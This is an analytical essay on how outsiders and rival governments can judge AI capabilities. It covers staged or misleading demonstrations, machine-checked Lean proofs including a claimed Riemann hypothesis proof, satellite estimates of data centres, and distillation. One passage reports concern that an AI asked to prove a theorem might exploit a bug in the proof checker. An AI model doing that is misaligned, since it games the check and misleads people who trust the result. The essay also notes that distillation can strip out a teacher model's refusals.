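The December figure may well have been correct. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing on each question. The two tests also used different sets of problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, as saying that every released version was smaller than the one it tested. The difference mattered to customers, who could not buy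 the system that produced the December figure. A foreign government might reasonably care more about that more expensive system, because it was closer to the limit of what OpenAI could do.

OpenAI had also paid for the test, and its contract with Epoch AI barred the institute from disclosing the funding without permission. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that when it later announced the partnership, it failed to explain the agreement on access to the data. This made it harder for outsiders to rule out contamination, though it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

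Meta's Llama 4 case was less defensible. In April 2025, the company entered Chatbot Arena with a version of its Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters. This version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but LMArena, which runs the ranking, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" what the model was, according to The Decoder (2025). The ordinary version came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Voters did prefer the customised version's answers, but their votes were poor evidence about the model Meta offered to the public.

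### Whether the risk of exposure keeps developers honest

A company may lose customers' trust if it is caught misleading the public, and this risk could make its demonstrations more credible. Outsiders corrected the record fairly quickly in four of these cases.

| Demonstration | Time until correction | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini video, 2023 | About a day | Bloomberg, to which Google confirmed its use of still images and text |
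| o3 score, 2024 | About four months, but two days after release | Epoch AI, by testing the released model |
| Llama 4 ranking, 2025 | About four days | LMArena, which published over 2,000 comparisons |
| GPT-5 Erdős claim, 2025 | Eight days at most | Bloom, who maintained the list of problems |

Competitors help with this too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called OpenAI's Erdős claim "embarrassing".

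But the table contains only demonstrations that somebody caught, and the quickest exposures are probably the easiest to find out about. Some tricks last much longer. The Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine, hid a human player inside its cabinet. Observers suspected this, but a full explanation appeared only after a fire destroyed the machine in 1854, more than eighty years after its first performance.

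Exposure also probably does companies little harm. Fortune (2023) reported that a Google vice-president called the Gemini video "completely real" at a conference days after Google had confirmed how it made the video. If a company expects to gain $10 million from a misleading demonstration and to lose $40 million if someone exposes it, the threat of exposure will deter the company only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. The threat deters a desperate company even less, because such a company may have little reputation left to protect.

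A secret state programme would face much less of this scrutiny. In each of the four cases, outsiders had something to examine, such as a released model, a record of votes or a list of named problems. A government could show foreign officials a video or a carefully prepared session and leave them nothing to examine afterwards. Its staff might go to prison for revealing how the demonstration worked. Britain hid the truth about Orange Herald even though the explosion was public.

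Such a government would still run some risk, because a spy or defector might reveal the trick or the system might fail in use, and the government's later claims would then be less believable. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a secret state programme staging an AI demonstration, but that is weak evidence that none has, since a successful deception would stay secret. Foreign officials who attend such a demonstration could learn far more if they brought their own problems, kept them secret until it began and watched every attempt.

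## AI results that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some AI demonstrations without relying on the developer's word. Anyone can try a model that is sold to the public, and a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable format. Such results are the best objection to the claim that AI demonstrations are easy to fake, because outsiders can sometimes verify them more directly than a nuclear test. American analysts needed almost three weeks to confirm the Soviet test of 1949, while in November 2026 mathematicians checked an AI-assisted proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics in about a day.

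### Models that anyone can run

When a developer puts a model on sale, a sceptic can give it new tasks, count the failures and repeat the test a week later. This prevents the developer from showing only the best of many attempts. New tasks also avoid contamination, because the training data cannot include a question the tester has just written. A developer might secretly have a person write the answers in one filmed conversation, but could hardly do so for millions of conversations a day. Rival governments cannot check a nuclear weapon this way, because no government lets its rivals test its bombs.

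A model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, allows an even stricter test. The tester can run it on a computer with no internet connection, which rules out hidden help from outside, and the developer cannot change that copy later. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, a tester cannot be sure that the same version answers every time.

A released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a mathematical result from an "unreleased research version" of Claude. Outsiders could check the proof but not try the model. Testers may also underestimate a released model by giving it poor instructions or too little computing time. A government that tests a rival's public model may therefore badly misjudge the rival's full capabilities.

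### Reports by outside examiners

A developer can also let an outsider test a model before release, as Anthropic did when Britain's AI Security Institute examined a Mythos model. If the examiner chooses the tasks and publishes every result, the developer loses most of its chance to pick favorable tasks or results. But the developer usually still decides which version the examiner tests, for how long, and with how much computing power.

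An outsider may not have the hardware to check an AI result. In 2026, Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that it had used AI to write in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The proof was 13 million lines of code, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. As he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he saw the code compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

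Buzzard had been working on his own Lean proof of the theorem, so he had little reason to flatter a competitor. The borrowed machine probably did not matter much either, because Anthropic would have had to rig it to mislead him. An examiner who measures how well a model plans a cyberattack depends far more on the developer, because the model's performance can change a good deal with its settings. A foreign government may not trust the examiner and usually cannot repeat the test.

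### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof contains the evidence for its own correctness, so nobody has to trust the developer or an examiner. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that the checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A false proof should fail this check regardless of how famous its author is or how well its announcement is received.

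"Checked in Lean" can still mislead people, usually because the computer has checked a different statement from the one they think it has. Buzzard gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, even though it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

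Lean code released with a mathematical result can fail to check the paper's main theorem. By Buzzard's count on Xena, this was true of about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's mass release of mathematics in October 2026, or roughly one in eight. In those cases the code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a guide to the early reactions, describes a subtler mismatch. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. A reader who trusted the written argument because of the Lean check would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

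### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points lie on the line where the real part of the input is ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

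On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong, so a sceptic had good reason to start out thinking this one was unlikely to be right. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. The code also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

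On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. It went through four questions that Buzzard had listed eight days earlier to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean.

| Question | How the checkers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real hypothesis? | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it |
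| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's own checker and several written independently all accepted the proof |

The answer to the first question is especially reassuring because Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the formal statement to suit their argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof.

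The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people had found several in Lean's checker and in others. Some people also worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner had never seen a model try this without being asked, but he had just written a checker, con-leche, to address the problem. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

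Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much of the checking on the first day. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC and that four proof-checking programs had accepted the result by about 22:00. One program reached a time limit on five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit. He also confirmed that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He then posted the exported proof with instructions, so anyone with a 64-thread machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes.

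Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. By then the proof could be wrong only if several independently written programs all had bugs that let the same mistake through. For the narrow claim that the theorem is true and somebody has proved it, this is better evidence than seismometers provide about the yield of an underground explosion.

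On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same statements, and Rubinstein reports that all six checking programs accepted it. The shorter proof is much easier to check, although few people doubted the result by then.

People still do not understand the proof well. Rubinstein is writing a guide for mathematicians with help from three AI systems, and the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People can read conventional proofs, but they may take months to find the mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months.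 Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

### A target named long in advance

A developer can still cherry-pick among valid proofs. A task that the developer did not choose addresses this problem. A skeptic can set the task, as Thomas Bloom did with the Erdős problems, or the developer can attempt one that others proposed long before.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was of the second kind. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof completed a list of 100 theorems that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had drawn up about 20 years earlier as a challenge for formal proof. But Claude could follow an existing human proof of the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof to copy, so contamination is a much less plausible explanation in that case.

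On the day of the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote that it had previously been reasonable to ask whether AI was "selectively picking off famous math problems" that suited it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

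People named the problem early. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that converts the solar system into computers to solve it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A proof had also carried a $1 million prize since 2000. No company could therefore have picked the problem in 2026 and falsely claimed that it had long been considered important.

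Fixing the target in advance strengthens the evidence more when many other targets would have been equally impressive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak system has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a famous conjecture each time it tries. A thousand attempts at one conjecture would give it a 0.1% chance of success, and a thousand at each of six would give it about a 0.6% chance of proving at least one. If a strong system would succeed 90% of the time in either case, success is about 900 times as likely from the strong system as from the weak one when a single target is named, and about 150 times as likely when any of the six would do. Even the lower ratio is strong evidence. Most of that strength comes from the difficulty of the problem, because a weak system is very unlikely to solve it even in thousands of attempts.

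The problem may be easier for a machine than its reputation suggests. Six months before the proof, Howlett (2026) wrote in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was trying to solve it, so people had not been working hard on it for all of the more than 160 years it went unproved. Forecasters still thought it was very hard. Just before the announcement, those on the forecasting site Metaculus put the likely date of a solution around 2035, though Mowshowitz points out that many of them do not keep their numbers up to date. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

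### Who did the work

Alpöge credited both himself and Claude with a substantial part in the discovery. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that he had himself and Claude try to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified "toy setting". He then guided the two of them to the right comparable situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe" and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

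Alpöge's main example concerns an older argument by Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for simpler mathematical objects called function fields. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times the same solution counts, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Work on the toy setting suggested using a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would partly replace multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X steps, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments.

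Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the proof required months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine's first report also contrasted months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

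Observers cannot tell from the Lean code how important Alpöge's guidance was. The code would be just as valid whether Claude had needed only one sentence of instruction or Alpöge had supplied every important idea. The checks therefore give almost no evidence for one possibility over the other, however many programs accept the proof. Debris from Orange Herald could have revealed how Britain got the bomb's yield, but a proof contains no comparable evidence of how it was produced.

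The length of the code is good evidence that a machine wrote nearly all of it, since Williams suggests that 17 million lines is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. It is much weaker evidence that a machine had the ideas. A team of people could have written the shorter version's 76,000 lines, so that version's length alone would have been much less informative about who wrote it.

Alpöge's account is probably more reliable than an advertisement. As an Anthropic employee, he has reason to praise Claude, but as a mathematician, he also has reason to claim the credit himself for solving the field's most famous problem. He was not careful about every detail. He announced that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Marcus repeated the figure two days later. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that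 Alpöge admitted the next day that the figure was a "joke" and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. The error did not affect the proof, but outsiders could not easily have caught it because he had not released the written version.

Outsiders also depend on the developer to learn how many attempts failed and how much time and computation the work took. Anthropic disclosed much of this for its August result, which came from an earlier, failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. By Anthropic's account, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It produced 31 million tokens (pieces of text) over the two sessions. The employee running it was not a mathematician and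 mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

The company also published detailed transcripts, which are useful evidence about the process, but a developer could publish only the transcript of its best session. Independent mathematicians could run a more convincing test by comparing the model's results on new problems with and without expert guidance. But that might teach competitors how the system works, so a developer has some reason to refuse.

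### From mathematics to power

A nuclear test shows other governments the effect they fear, whereas a proof shows them one ability, from which they have to guess at others that matter more to an army or an economy. The theorem itself gives Anthropic almost no new power, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences.

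Yudkowsky finds the wider implications alarming. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. A weapon typically needs about 90%, so the uranium would not be an immediate danger, but the same process might soon produce material that was. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

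The comparison is more worrying than the percentages alone make it look, because enriching uranium to 15% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Engineers can calculate this from physics, but nobody has a similar calculation for how far an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is from one that can win a war. The analogy partly assumes that this distance is short.

Williams takes seriously the possibility that the skill needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus argues that the proof does not mean AI has reached general intelligence, because the AI needed a human guide.

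Yudkowsky's claim is about tasks with a definite test, and Williams's doubts are mainly about tasks without one, so their views conflict less than they seem to. A rival mainly needs to know how much power depends on work that a computer can check quickly. A computer can often quickly check whether a reported software flaw is real, so the proof should make a government somewhat more worried about cyberattacks. Running supply lines and judging what an enemy will do are much harder to check, because the results come slowly and their causes are often unclear. A new weapon or drug is somewhere in between, since people can test it, but each test may take months or years and cost a great deal.

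Anthropic's shares were down about 12% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis* (Lee, 2026), but prices fall for many reasons, so investors' reactions did not settle the matter. On one betting market, the chance of somebody resolving P versus NP, the central open problem in computer science, before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% within about a week of the proof. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought the earlier price had been too low.

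## What physical evidence an AI programme leaves

A rival can learn something about an AI developer without waiting for a demonstration. The data centres that train and run the most advanced models use as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the buildings show up in satellite images. But outsiders mostly see how much computing capacity a developer has, which is a rather poor guide to what its models can do.

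### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | Where outsiders find it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling equipment | Satellite and drone images | Who uses the computers inside |
| Power supply | Images of substations and generators, local permits | Whether the owner will build everything it has planned |
| Chip purchases | Sales estimates, company statements | Which site the chips went to |
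| Spending | Company accounts | How much of it pays for training new models |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, researchers' publications | What the new staff are working on |

From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for surveying these sites lists three features that together distinguish a data centre: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often includes their number and power.

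Evidence about staff is harder to interpret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a secret bomb project. A rival could infer less from a similar silence today, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

### Measuring a data centre from above

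Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates

power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the institute counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, implies about 212 megawatts.

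Epoch AI expects 80% of its data centre power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site that it puts at 100 megawatts will usually have between about 70 and 140. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

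The survey also misses many sites. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Other organisations do similar work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that one of them, SemiAnalysis, sells its model to companies. A government with its own satellites and spies can presumably do better than Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis.

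Analysts can use these methods on a rival country's data centres without its cooperation. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a large site in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computers. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured "ghosts" in another showed that the fans were turning.

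Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the three buildings already running had as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate. Even if Horinger were at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would have about eight times its computing power. This is strong evidence of the two sites' relative size, and it didn't require a demonstration by either company.

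### Why computing is a poor guide to capability

A model's capability depends on how much computing its developer uses and how well the developer uses it. A simple version of the relation is

effective computing = operations used in training × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields, and it rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that it rises about sixfold a year. If so, a developer can reach the same level a year later with a sixth of the computing:

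computing needed after t years = computing needed today ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>

A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after. At this rate, methods would improve enough in 18 months to make up for the 14-fold difference between Horinger and Colossus 2.

By the same arithmetic, better satellite images would not help much. Misjudging a site's power by a factor of 1.4 is equivalent to only about ten weeks of progress in methods. If a government measured a rival's computing perfectly but did not know whether the rival's methods were a year ahead of its own or a year behind, its estimate of the rival's effective computing would still cover a 36-fold range.

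The sixfold figure is an average and may not apply to every developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help much more in large training runs. In one invented example, a new model design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A rival with little computing power would get less from such a method even if it knew every detail. Computing power therefore matters somewhat more than the simple formula implies, and the largest data centres are still worth watching.

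### How far outside estimates have been wrong

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of how much computing it used had typically been too high. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure that day. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish still considered computing an important foundation for AI research but said that much of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms.

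The statement does not cover every model. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the figure, and a company might want to seem more efficient than its competitors. But McCandlish also argued for regulating models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the earlier threshold. According to 凤凰网, he thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that only wanted to look efficient would have less reason to ask for that.

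A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can be done at a fairly small site. In theory, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If each chip sustained 30% of that, 22,000 chips would finish the run in 90 days. They would need about 30 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the capacity of the four buildings at Horinger. Epoch AI acknowledges that its survey is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts.

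Spending would not reveal the run either. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $95 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the run would account for about 1% of that quarter's total. The rest covers everything from failed experiments to answering customers' questions, and a rival who sees only the total cannot tell how the company divides it.

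### Mistaking a rival's progress

Arnold examined what these uncertainties could mean for governments in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The article is a criticism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. To carry out such a threat at the right time, a state has to know how far its rival has got. Arnold sees four problems:

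- Chips, computing and data centres may be the wrong things to watch, because a developer can also advance through new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before an intelligence agency has understood them.
- Many laboratories do the work, some of them at several sites, and an agency would have to watch them all.
- Spying can itself make a conflict worse, since a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it.

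The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the first problem. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. DeepSeek's developers attributed this partly to better algorithms. The United States had been watching Chinese AI for years, but the model still surprised senior American officials and investors, who learned what DeepSeek could do when it released the model.

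Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, a state sees a threat that does not exist. American officials might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that the country was about to take the lead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. If they sabotaged the project, China might retaliate. In a false negative, a state misses a real threat, for instance because its spies fail to notice a powerful new model design.

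When the evidence is weak, it is hard to avoid either attacking a harmless project or missing a real threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip stockpile would appear with probability 0.9 if China were racing for dominance and 0.6 if it were only expanding its cloud services. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an official who thought a race for dominance was 20% likely should raise that estimate only to 27% after seeing the stockpile. An attack based on the stockpile alone would hit a harmless project nearly three times out of four, but ignoring the stockpile would mean missing a real threat more than a quarter of the time.

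Arnold also worries about deliberate deception. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to make its progress look slower than it is, whereas most staged demonstrations are meant to make progress look faster. A rival therefore cannot assume that AI developers exaggerate.

### Large sites, leaks and spies

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives several reasons to think rivals would still notice enough. Computing for advanced AI is currently very centralised. Even a rapid acceleration in AI research would probably take months or years, which should leave time to detect it. American laboratories probably also lack the security to stop China from following their technical work. Delaney accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but thinks it would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

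The point about centralised computing is strongest for a developer trying to lead the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers keeping the largest data centres from overheating are hard to hide. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a developer that wants to keep up probably has to build something visible.

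Watching for large sites is less useful when the worry is that a rival will reach a fixed level of ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. The computing needed to reach any fixed level keeps falling, so a training run that requires a conspicuous site this year may fit into an ordinary-looking one in two years. Rented computing makes monitoring harder still. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from larger companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret.

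Leaks can fill some of these gaps. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and how it trained its models, details no satellite could have supplied. But a leaked remark can be mistaken or planted, and the analysts had to compare Liang's claims with technical papers and supply-chain data to judge whether they were plausible.

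Spies who read a laboratory's internal documents should learn far more than anyone studying its roof, but they would need the right documents. An obvious target is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A spy who stole only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, because pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

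Even people allowed inside a laboratory can remain unsure what the evidence there shows. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither they nor Anthropic's own researchers were certain how to put it together. The published report also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers. A foreign agency would probably see less than METR did, and would have nobody to ask about what it saw.

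Developers could publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot currently see what is happening inside these labs, and reports figures on how the company allocates its computing and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. Until they do, rivals must rely on the company's own reporting.

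### The missing explosion

Nuclear programmes also have visible inputs, such as reactors and enrichment plants, but the link between those inputs and a weapon is much more stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and better designs do not cut that amount by five-sixths every year. An inspector who knows how much plutonium a country has can therefore estimate how many bombs it could make.

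Forecasts of a nuclear programme's progress can be badly wrong, as the American ones were before the Soviet test of 1949. Radioactive debris from the explosion exposed the error within weeks. Training a powerful AI model produces no comparable evidence. The fans on a data centre's roof run whether the chips inside are training a breakthrough model, training a failure or answering customers' questions, so a government that has misjudged a rival's AI may not find out until somebody releases the model, leaks its results or uses it.

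## How quickly rivals can imitate or distil a model

Once a developer releases a model, rivals can start copying it through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs so that theirs acquires some of its abilities. Rivals can also catch up through their own research, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they used distillation or research. Either way, rivals have recently caught up within months, so a demonstration is poor evidence of who will be ahead a year later.

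### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer goes through four steps:

1. Collect questions, such as programming tasks or mathematical problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Discard the poor answers, for instance by running each program to see whether it works.
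4. Train the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token, or piece of text, at a time. The training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on questions that only resemble those in its training data.

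Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, takes much less computation than having the model discover those answers itself. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a good teacher model can supply one immediately. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

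### What a student learns

Reasoning skill transfers well through distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One of these distilled models scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.8% for R1 itself. The same starting model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without R1's examples. The competition has 30 questions, so the distilled model answered about two fewer correctly than R1, and the other model about ten fewer.

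Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a student model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would have cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour, and the student's score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50%. But the student was a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained at far greater expense, and it probably knew most of the mathematics it needed. The examples mainly taught it to reason at greater length.

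A model trained to copy another learns less if it cannot see the other model's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student that learned from the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and one that saw only summaries solved 71.8%. SWE-bench Verified is an older test of fixing software. Each student's gain from training depends on what it could do beforehand.

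Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer in the same way, because the student's developer can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data, and the student then has none to imitate.

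Some copied models may also look stronger on popular tests than they are elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that new Chinese models seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks. The next day, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall in this assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3's abilities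 were therefore uneven, but distillation may not be the reason, since Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills.
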